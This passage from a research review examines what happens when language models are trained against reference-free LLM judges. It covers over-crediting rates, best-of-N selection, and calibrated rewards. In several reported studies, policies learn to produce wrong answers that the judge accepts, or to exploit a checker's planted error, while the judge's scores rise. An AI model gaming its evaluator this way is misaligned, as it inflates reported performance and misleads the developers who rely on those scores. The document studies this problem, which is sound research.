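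Some real systems restrict models just as severely. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on hard competition problems with forced function calling, which makes a model reply only with arguments for a software function. The model wrote no reasoning before the arguments, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with 34% when the prompt asked for detailed JSON. Still, a developer training a model to solve maths problems would be unlikely to stop it from reasoning first. Zhou's format is best understood as a way to create many wrong answers on questions with a reliable key. Its results don't predict how much ordinary training would inflate scores. Zhou also ran self-play with reasoning switched on, but with only one seed.

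### Selection among programs

Zhou's best-of-N experiments provide better evidence on models that can reason. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, with a limit of more than 24,000 tokens of reasoning and code per attempt. The same model then judged all 1,920 programs. For each N, Zhou averaged over every possible set of N programs, with a random choice among those the judge accepted, so the order of the programs didn't affect the results.

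When the number of programs to choose from increased from one to sixteen, the judge's pass rate rose from about 47% to about 88%, while the share of chosen programs that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%. About 2 points of the judge's 41-point rise were therefore real. The gap between the two rates grew from 20 points to 58.8, and the 95% interval for the final gap is 51 to 67 points. When Zhou generated all the programs again with other seeds, the gap averaged about 55 points.

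The real gain is tiny even though this judge's discrimination on the code problems was 0.44, higher than on GSM8K. Discrimination pools all the problems together, so a judge that accepts most programs for easy problems and rejects most for hard ones will look informative, even if it can't tell which of sixteen attempts at the same problem is right. Only the ability to distinguish between attempts at the same problem helps with selection.

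*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this difference directly. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scoring answer captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Ties were a large part of the problem, since two answers to the same prompt received identical scores about two-thirds of the time. Zhou's accept-or-reject verdicts produce even more ties.

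Zhou also tested Mistral's Ministral-3-8B as both policy and judge on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. With sixteen answers per problem, the gap reached 0.348. This figure is much less reliable because the model ran out of space on 21% of its answers and the program couldn't find a final answer in 32%. If the judge accepts an answer that the program can't read, the gap grows even if the mathematics is correct.

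Zhou therefore recalculated the gap for single answers in two ways. It was 0.14 on the 300 of 480 answers that were complete and readable, and 0.09 when Zhou counted every incomplete or unreadable answer as a rejection by the judge. Both figures are above zero, so the judge was too lenient even by the more cautious count. Because they cover only single answers, they don't confirm how fast the gap grows with N.

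### Training on worked solutions

Best-of-N doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't show what happens when a policy that reasons trains against a judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tests this on GSM8K. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked solutions, reaching accuracies of 0.33 and 0.61. They then trained with GRPO against reference-free judges from several model families for 150 to 250 steps. At 64 answers per step, that is 9,600 to 16,000 answers, many times more than in Zhou's loop.

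The judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. Zhou's pattern therefore doesn't depend on DPO or on putting the answer before the working. However, this study used no KL-divergence penalty, which favours inflation, and it measured accuracy on only 200 problems, which leaves a standard error of more than 3 points and can hide gains.

Real gains and inflation can also occur in the same run. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a policy on an evaluator's answers to questions about the policy's solutions, such as whether a solution is correct. Accuracy on reasoning problems first rose strongly, then levelled off. When training continued far past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to make the evaluator say yes to wrong solutions. A test of such a run could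 therefore show either real improvement or inflation, depending on when it was done.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest counterpart to Zhou's loop as a comparison in *Confidence as a Reward*, and it had a better outcome. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored its own solutions and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The policy reasoned step by step before answering, and the judge wrote a short justification before its score. With this setup, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 90.4% to 92.1%, a gain of only about 23 questions but almost the same as the 92.3% that DPO reached with pairs from the answer key. A second iteration added nothing. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.0% after the first iteration and fell to 72.4% after the second. Du and colleagues did not track how the judge's pass rate changed, so some inflation may have accompanied the gain. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that,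 with GRPO, a calibrated judge without reference answers raised MATH500 accuracy by 4.65 points, the same as the answer key.

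## When does training against such a judge produce real gains?

Training against a reference-free judge produces real gains when the judge can distinguish the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones, and can still do so after training has changed those answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor provide the strongest evidence that this can happen. In other experiments, the policy improved at first and then learned to exploit the reward.

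### A judge that matched the answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 5,584 problems from MATH, the set of competition problems that MATH500 is drawn from, and changed only the reward between runs. Each run had 100 steps of 32 problems, with eight answers per problem, for a total of 25,600 answers. The policy reasoned step by step before giving its final answer. They measured the result of every run with the answer key.

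| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH500 | Problems solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% |
| Judge, ordinary readout | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| Judge, trained readout | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% |

The judge has about 26 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the policy. It reads a problem and an answer, and an extra output layer gives the probability that the final answer is correct, without a written critique. Language models tend to favour an option because of its position in a list, so Agnihotri and Kapoor run the judge twice, once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" listed first, and average the two results.

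To calibrate this probability, so that it matches how often such answers are correct, they took 1,024 answers of known correctness, written by four other models, and fitted two numbers to them:

reward = σ( 1.036 · log( p / (1 − p) ) − 0.556 )

Here p is the judge's raw probability and σ is the logistic function. The formula turns a raw 0.9 into 0.85 and a raw 0.5 into 0.36. The formula's two parameters stayed fixed during training, and the judge never saw the reference answers.

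Calibration changes the size of the policy updates. The GRPO variant used here doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.55 and 0.45 move the policy much less than scores of 0.95 and 0.05. Calibration doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't fix a judge that scores wrong answers above correct ones. It also isn't enough on its own. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

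The experiment doesn't show that calibration caused the gain, because no run used uncalibrated scores. The ordinary readout in the table uses the same underlying model, prompt and calibration procedure, but takes the probability from the model's next-token prediction instead of the trained output layer. It finished 1.3 points behind (p = 0.16), and two evaluations of a single checkpoint gave 73.9% and 74.85%, so it is unclear whether either readout is better. The safest conclusion is that a much larger judge improved a small policy with either readout.

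Every run also recorded which training answers were correct, so any over-crediting would have been visible during training. The trained readout's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy for all 100 steps, and the ordinary readout's stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below. The judge also ranked answers to the same problem well, which matters because GRPO learns from those rankings and a stable average could hide errors that cancel out. When only one of eight answers was correct, the trained readout gave it the top score 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

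The gain was largest on the hardest of MATH500's five levels, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. The policy's average solution also grew from 837 tokens to 1,056. It grew almost as much, to 1,049 tokens, when the reward came from the answer key instead, so the added length was probably useful reasoning rather than padding to raise the judge's score.

### What the random-reward run rules out

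Reinforcement learning can raise a benchmark score even when the reward contains no information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 when trained with random rewards and 29.1 points when trained with correct ones. Without the random-reward run, a developer could have credited a useless judge with most of the improvement.

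Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule reinforces existing model behaviors, such as reasoning in the form of code. Another is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third is that strong models improve under almost any reward. The gains were small or negative on Llama models and largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

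In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, training on the judge's reward beat training on a random reward by 4.0 points (95% interval 2.05 to 6.05), so the gain depended on information in the judge's scores. This control can't entirely rule out memorisation, because any informative reward, including one based on the answer key, might help a policy recall solutions from its original training data. On 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the judge's reward raised scores by 3.3 points and the answer key raised them by 3.4, but the judge's gain could be chance (p = 0.09).

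All these results come from one random seed, and the intervals cover uncertainty about the test problems but not variation between training runs. The absence of inflation may also be specific to this run, since two of Zhou's five Gemma runs showed no inflation either. Both authors work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, but they have released it publicly, so other researchers can repeat the test.

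### Hard problems weaken the judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the base policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. When all eight attempts fail, an answer key provides no signal, so they gave partial credit for progress:

reward = P + (1 − P) · 0.5 · progress

P is the calibrated probability that the final answer is correct, and progress is the judge's estimate of the fraction of steps completed before the first error. If P is 0.1 and progress is 0.5, the reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.33.

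One experiment tested whether the judge was finding real errors. The policy restarted each of 800 failed answers from just before and just after the step the judge had flagged. It reached the correct answer 13.3% of the time from before the flagged step and 6.9% from after it. With a randomly chosen step, the two rates were about equal.

Training on this reward raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, while training on the same hard problems with the answer key raised it to 75.3%. The judge's 1.9-point gain over the base policy is statistically significant, but its 1.2-point shortfall against the key isn't. Accuracy on the training problems still suggests the shortfall is real, since it averaged 19.6% over the last ten steps with the judge and 23.0% with the key. Adding progress credit to the answer key gave a MATH500 accuracy of 75.7%, which is not significantly different from the key alone.

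The judge was overconfident on these problems. Its estimated probability of correctness, P, averaged 0.28, but only 0.17 of the answers were correct. It had been calibrated on answers that were correct about twice as often, and that calibration did not transfer. With progress credit included, correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0.

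This kind of overconfidence differs from the growing leniency in self-play. With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge accepted about 65% of correct answers and 9% to 10% of wrong ones, and the share of wrong answers it accepted did not rise during training. Those rates imply a pass rate of about 0.19, only 0.02 above accuracy, so most of the overstatement came from wrong answers that scored below the cut-off.

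### With fixed error rates, discrimination sets the direction

A judge can make many mistakes and still improve a policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives an equation for how accuracy changes under GRPO when the judge's error rates are constant. Let *a* be accuracy on a question and J the judge's discrimination, which is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR). The average reward is the pass rate, FPR + J · *a*. On average, a correct answer earns (1 − *a*) · J more than this and a wrong one earns *a* · J less, a difference of J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the difference in advantage is J/σ.

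Two more factors determine how far that difference moves the policy. The policy must write both correct and wrong answers for there to be anything to compare, and this makes the change in the log-odds of a correct answer proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). Converting log-odds back into accuracy multiplies by *a*(1 − *a*) again. With a learning rate η, the result is:

change in accuracy per step ≈ η · (J / σ) · [*a*(1 − *a*)]²

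Every term except J is positive, so accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and falls if J is negative. A random reward has a J of zero, so it makes a good control. The size of J also affects how fast the policy learns. For the judge in the opening example, with a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.50 and a policy that is right 40% of the time, J/σ is 0.84. Learning therefore starts about 2.4 times slower than with a perfect judge, which would give 2.04. If *a* is zero, nothing changes however good the judge is, because there are no correct answers to reinforce.

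Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers then flipped some verdicts at random. The base policy solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. These are averages over five runs:

| Discrimination | FPR | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
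| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The two rows with a discrimination of 0.3 show that false positives slow learning more than false negatives do. At an accuracy of 12.8%, most answers are wrong, so a high FPR adds a lot of random variation to the reward. This raises σ to 0.44, compared with 0.19 when all the errors are false negatives, and in the equation a larger σ means slower learning.

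The title's claim that noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate is less certain. All runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when their accuracies were still far apart, so they don't show that noisy and clean rewards lead to the same final accuracy. The same theory predicts different final accuracies when training includes a KL penalty, because the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that point depends on J. The amount of noise a model can tolerate also varies across other experiments with random flips. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH500, close to its 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning.

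### What fixed error rates leave out

When researchers flip verdicts at random, every style of wrong answer is equally likely to pass. A real judge accepts some mistakes far more often than others, and the policy can move towards those. In the earlier example, the judge accepts 20% of clumsy mistakes and 95% of tidy ones. Suppose it also accepts 96% of correct answers. If the policy's answers are 20% correct, 48% tidy mistakes and 32% clumsy mistakes, the pass rate is 0.71 and J is 0.31.

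A correct answer earns 0.25 more than the average reward, a tidy mistake 0.24 more and a clumsy mistake 0.51 less, so training encourages correct answers and tidy mistakes almost equally. If the clumsy mistakes disappear while correct answers and tidy mistakes keep their relative proportions, accuracy reaches only 0.29 while the pass rate reaches 0.95. J is then 0.01, so accuracy improves extremely slowly from there. With J fixed at 0.31, the equation would have predicted that accuracy rises to 1. If the policy finds a kind of mistake that the judge accepts more often than correct answers, J becomes negative and accuracy falls.

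Accuracy can fall even while J is positive. Rad and colleagues give a general form of their equation for many kinds of answer, in which each kind grows according to its share of the output multiplied by its advantage, which favors common kinds. Suppose 5% of answers are correct and always pass, 75% are tidy mistakes that pass 90% of the time, and 20% are clumsy mistakes that pass 20% of the time. J is 0.25, but at first the tidy mistakes grow so quickly that correct answers become rarer.

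Self-play on GSM8K fits this account. In the run for which Zhou reports both error rates, discrimination fell from 0.313 to 0.059 but stayed positive. Under a rule based on its sign, accuracy should have risen, but it did not. Zhou used DPO, to which the GRPO equation applies only loosely, but the same process could occur there because most of the training pairs probably contrasted two wrong answers. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift during training and that they tested only fixed rates.

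Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted an error in the checker for an arithmetic task, so that it accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. The policy did not exploit another planted error that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat what triggers the error. They list a theory of such errors under GRPO as an open problem.

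### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a judge's error rates are known, developers can correct each reward before training on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. Its backward correction applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each verdict, replacing a verdict *r* of 1 or 0 with (*r* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.50, an accepted answer earns 1.25 and a rejected one −1.25. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, the same as under an error-free judge.

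The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FNR. It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of FNR − 1. These weights average zero on correct answers and −J on wrong ones, so the expected update makes wrong answers less likely. Because the correction doesn't divide by J, it is more stable when the judge is poor. Both corrections have to bypass GRPO's usual normalisation, which would undo any correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards.

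In one test, Cai and colleagues made the false-negative rate depend on how the policy formatted its answer. Uncorrected training reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, while their two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. In another test, with a rule-based checker's real errors, uncorrected training raised the same model's accuracy to 31.6%. Estimating how often the checker rejected correct answers and applying the forward correction raised it to 33.7%. Training directly on a language-model judge's verdicts gave lower accuracy than training on the rule-based checker's rewards for all four models in the study, and it reduced Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy from 12.6% to 8.7%.

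These corrections are unlikely to stop a policy from exploiting a judge. They give every accepted answer the same value, so a neatly written wrong answer that the judge accepts still gets the same reward as an accepted correct one. Gupta and Joshi note that no one has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. They also note that the forward correction failed on reference labels made from a model's own wrong answers, even when it used the true error rates.

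### Self-training that worked, and self-training that collapsed

A model can improve by judging itself when answers are easy to check. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO and used a frozen copy of the model as the judge. Their first task was Countdown, in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. Making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking (7 × 3) − 2 takes only two operations. The judge saw only the final expression, so the policy couldn't raise its reward with a persuasive explanation.

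Whether training produced real gains depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. Simonds and colleagues tried four versions. The judge's false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) fell at first with all four, so a developer who stopped measuring early would have judged them all safe. With three of them, the policy later learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the rate rose sharply. With the most explicit prompt, performance improved by about 20%, the same as with a program that checked every answer.

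The same model also improved on simple integrals, although the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were both around 10% and the false-positive rate rose slowly during training. On a 20-problem exam from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, the model's score rose 8 points to 43%, a gain of less than two problems. A stronger policy judged by GPT-4o gained more, improving from 50% to 67% even though GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. The judge therefore doesn't have to be the better solver, at least for integrals, where checking an answer by differentiating it is easier than finding it.

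Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tracked a reference-free reward over a longer training run, using majority voting instead of a judge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem, and those that matched the most common final answer earned a reward of 1. When trained on MATH or older AIME problems, the model improved about as much on held-out competition problems as it did with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with the answer key, then peaked after 400 to 600 steps and collapsed.

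The policy collapsed because the reward is highest when all 32 answers agree, whether or not they are right, so it can earn the highest reward by giving the same answer to every problem. After the collapse, the policy wrote nearly random text followed by an answer that barely depended on the question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a policy trained by majority vote that reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the only combination of model and subject that remained stable under majority voting was a maths-specialised Qwen model trained on MATH.

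Majority voting works early in training because most of its rewards are correct even when most of the answers it chooses are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was initially correct for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched the wrong majority. This protection disappears as the policy's answers become more alike. Some of the early gain may also be unrelated to the votes, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained 21.4 points from random rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes when label-free training works as an open question.

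Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. They could stop training at the peak, which they located using correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems. They could keep the base policy's majority answers fixed throughout training, which performed about as well and was much more stable. Or they could train on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could select without an answer key by measuring how strongly the base policy's answers agreed.

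### How the two main experiments differ

Zhou's self-play and the MATH training run of Agnihotri and Kapoor reached opposite results, but they differ in almost every respect.

| | Zhou, self-play on GSM8K | Agnihotri and Kapoor, training on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and policy | The same 4-billion-parameter model | A 26-billion-parameter judge and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy |
| Base accuracy on the test set | 20.9% | 72.2% |
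| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |
| Judge's output | Written score, reduced to accept or reject | Calibrated probability, used directly |
| Training | DPO on pairs from 1,024 answers | GRPO on 25,600 answers |
| Gain from a perfect reward | About 3 points | 4.75 points |
| Gain from the judge | −0.7 points | 4.65 points |

Both studies isolate the effect of the reward's source. Zhou includes a comparison run rewarded from an answer key, and Agnihotri and Kapoor include both answer-key and random-reward runs. Agnihotri and Kapoor also isolate the effect of the readout and find no clear effect on accuracy. Neither study compares calibrated probabilities with accept-or-reject verdicts in otherwise identical runs.

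Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the inflation. In the hard-problem run, the judge's FPR stayed level even though only 17% of the policy's answers were correct, a smaller share than in Zhou's experiment. But that run lasted only 50 steps and also used partial credit. Zhou's self-play run with reasoning on can't separate the effects of reasoning and accuracy, because reasoning raised accuracy to 84% before self-play began.

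A larger judge isn't always necessary, since the self-judging model on Countdown and the one Du and colleagues trained on GSM8K both improved. More training doesn't explain the better result on MATH. The small Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO on GSM8K showed inflation after fewer answers, even though they reasoned first. But 25,600 answers may be too few to reveal a late collapse, as Shafayat and colleagues generated more than 200,000 before accuracy peaked on DAPO. Repeating the MATH run with Qwen3-1.7B as its own judge would show how much of the gain depended on the larger model, but neither study includes this test.

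## Where is over-crediting largest?

Over-crediting is largest when the policy is often wrong and the judge can't easily detect the errors. The policy's accuracy limits how many wrong answers the judge can accept. The share it does accept depends on whether it can answer the question itself, whether the mistake is visible in the text, and how strict the grading prompt is.

### When the policy is often wrong

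Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Qwen3 models of four sizes, each acting as its own judge. The results are averages over three runs on a fixed sample of 128 GSM8K test questions.

| Parameters | Accuracy before | FPR before | Pass rate after | Accuracy after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.180 | 0.673 | 0.794 | 0.159 | 0.635 |
| 4 billion | 0.305 | 0.652 | 0.909 | 0.299 | 0.609 |
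| 8 billion | 0.320 | 0.441 | 0.951 | 0.331 | 0.620 |
| 14 billion | 0.422 | 0.608 | 0.922 | 0.391 | 0.531 |

The 4-billion-parameter model scores higher here than its 0.209 on the full test set because this sample is easier. The least accurate model ended with the largest gap and the most accurate with the smallest, as we would expect if the number of wrong answers limits the gap. The pattern is weak in between, since accuracy nearly doubled from the smallest model to the 8-billion one while the gap shrank by only 0.015. With 128 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. Because each model judges its own answers, changing the model size changes both the policy and the judge, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

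Letting the policy reason before it answers makes a much bigger difference. In the runs that allowed this, accuracy before training was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap was only 0.086 to 0.125. In one of these runs, on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play, but the gap stayed at 0.086 because only about 16% of the answers were wrong. On TruthfulQA, the policy was right even more often and the gap was slightly negative, so the judge must have rejected at least 4.6% of correct answers.

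The gap depends on how often the particular policy fails, so a hard benchmark doesn't necessarily produce a large one. Before any training, Qwen3-4B had a gap of 0.086 on the two hardest levels of MATH, where it reasoned step by step and reached an accuracy of 0.637. Its gap was 0.507 on the much easier GSM8K problems when it had to answer without reasoning. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge overrated the policy only when they restricted training to problems that the policy usually got wrong.

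A more accurate policy makes fewer mistakes, but a judge may find them harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models answer questions, then judge one another's answers by reasoning to a verdict without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't just due to the stronger model failing on different problems. Weaker models more often made visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

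A higher false positive rate (FPR) can cancel much of the benefit of higher accuracy. If a judge accepts every correct answer, an FPR of 0.32 over-credits a policy that is right 40% of the time by 0.19. An FPR of 0.83 over-credits a policy that is right 80% of the time by 0.17, even though that policy makes a third as many mistakes.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues also sorted the problems by how often the 15 models solved them. Judges accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, but the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no consistent trend. Judges often worked out their own solution for comparison, and that solution was more likely to be wrong on harder problems. In the hard group, 39% of wrongful rejections involved an error in the judge's own solution. Over-crediting therefore seems to increase with difficulty mainly because the policy is wrong more often.

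### When the judge can't answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) tested whether judges grade worse on questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, such as how much a telephone lease adds to a company's expenses for the year, and provided full answers. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot benchmark. Fifteen of the 40 MT-Bench reference answers, written by GPT-4, were wrong or badly reasoned, so the researchers fixed them first.

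Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict and had five of the models judge the rest. Each judge reasoned before giving a verdict, and the researchers used its majority verdict from five attempts. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when a judge always agrees with the human annotators and 0 when it agrees no more often than expected by chance.

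| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Four of the five judges agreed far less with the annotators on questions that the judges themselves had answered incorrectly. The fifth, Yi, graded poorly whether or not it had answered correctly. Questions that a judge can't answer are probably harder to grade for other reasons too, but agreement on those same questions rose sharply when the judge had an expert's answer.

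Giving a judge its own answer as the reference doesn't solve this. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair, its kappa on questions it had got wrong was 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own answer and 0.83 with the expert's answer. A good reference can matter more than a strong judge. When grading single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references reached a kappa of 0.63, while the much stronger GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own answers as references. When comparing pairs of responses, the two set-ups scored about the same (0.85 and 0.86) on F1, another measure of accuracy.

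The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked nearly as well as references written by experts, with an average kappa across the judges of 0.61 compared with 0.69 for the experts' references. When people deliberately edited the references to be wrong, the average kappa was 0.21, lower than the 0.46 without any reference.

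A low kappa doesn't by itself show over-crediting, because kappa also falls when a judge rejects correct answers. Krumdick and colleagues therefore measured the error rates separately. On average, judges accepted more wrong answers when the answers were their own, and the difference was especially large when they had no reference or only one they had written themselves. This is a particular problem for self-play, because a policy tends to make mistakes on questions that the same model can't answer as a judge either. But in Zhou's GSM8K experiments, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers and 48% of Qwen3-4B's, although the two figures come from different samples.

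A judge can accept wrong answers even to questions it can solve itself. Qwen3-4B can solve nearly all the GSM8K problems, yet as a judge it accepted most of the wrong answers to them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more problems were also better judges, but on hard problems they were only slightly better.

### When the text doesn't show whether the answer is correct

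A judge that reads a program without running it has to predict what the program will do. A loop that stops one item too early looks almost the same as a correct one. A judge has the same difficulty when it reads an agent's account of its own work and can't check what happened.

Zhou also had two larger models judge the LiveCodeBench programs that Qwen3-1.7B had written and judged itself.

| Judge | FPR | TPR | Gap |
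|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own programs | 0.445 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.600 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.257 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

The last two gaps follow from the error rates and an accuracy of 0.301. All three judges assessed the same policy's programs, so the differences come from the judges. Gemma was the largest of the three and over-credited the most, so size alone doesn't make a model good at reading code. Even the best judge accepted about a quarter of the wrong programs.

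Other researchers have found under-crediting instead. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program, and asked five models whether each program met its written requirement. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o accepted only 2.4% of buggy programs and rejected 26.2% of correct ones. Half the programs were correct, so its overall acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points too low. On MBPP, a larger set, the five models accepted 4% to 10% of buggy programs and rejected 35% to 75% of correct ones.

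The models' reasons for rejecting correct code were usually definite but false. In 48% of 4,190 such explanations, the stated reason was an error in the program's logic, often without an example input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it was a requirement that the task didn't contain.

The studies may disagree largely because their bugs came from different sources. Jin and Chen used known defects from existing benchmarks, many of them planted by changing a correct program, for example by replacing an operator. Zhou's wrong programs were a model's failed attempts at harder problems, so they are closer to what a judge grades in training. Even among benchmark bugs, some kinds are much easier to miss. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B accepted 40% of the buggy programs in QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms with known defects.

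*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also reports errors in both directions. Its judges significantly underrated code written by people. They also accepted faulty code, most often (37% of cases) because they missed wrong behaviour, such as a missing check for empty values that the task explicitly required. Code is therefore easy to misjudge without running it, but whether a judge accepts or rejects too much depends on the programs and the prompt.

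### When the prompt is lenient

Zhou had several models judge the same 1,920 programs under a strict prompt and a more lenient one. These are the gaps after best-of-N selection with sixteen programs per problem.

| Judge | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | +0.722 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | +0.155 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.522 | +0.637 |

The 0.83 change for the Llama judge came entirely from the prompt, because the programs and their unit-test results stayed the same. The changes for Ministral and Gemma are less certain, because Zhou used compressed versions of Ministral, and of Gemma with the lenient prompt, on a cloud service.

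The Llama judge's error rates in the earlier test of single programs explain the swing. It accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones with the strict prompt, and 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones with the lenient prompt. Its discrimination, the difference between those two rates, was 0.10 with the strict prompt and 0.05 with the lenient one, so the prompt mostly changed how often the judge accepted programs and had little effect on how well it separated correct programs from wrong ones. At an accuracy of 0.301, those rates give a gap for single programs of −0.27 under the strict prompt and +0.63 under the lenient one.

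By these figures, the strict prompt would give a safer reward, since every program it accepted was correct. But it would reward very few programs. Each run also had only about 70 wrong programs, so the true FPR could be a few percent even though the observed FPR was zero. The earlier calculation for rare errors shows that training could still exploit a rate that low.

A strict prompt does not reliably make a judge strict. The GSM8K judge in self-play had instructions to grade strictly but accepted 65% of wrong answers. On complete and readable AIME answers, Ministral still had a gap of 0.14 under the strict prompt, compared with 0.29 under the lenient one.

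Small changes to the task can have similar effects. When Jin and Chen also asked GPT-4o to explain its verdict, the share of buggy HumanEval programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero, but the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 26.2% to 58.5%. The same change made Mistral-Small accept more buggy programs, 14.6% instead of 6.7%, so developers have to test a prompt on the judge that will use it.

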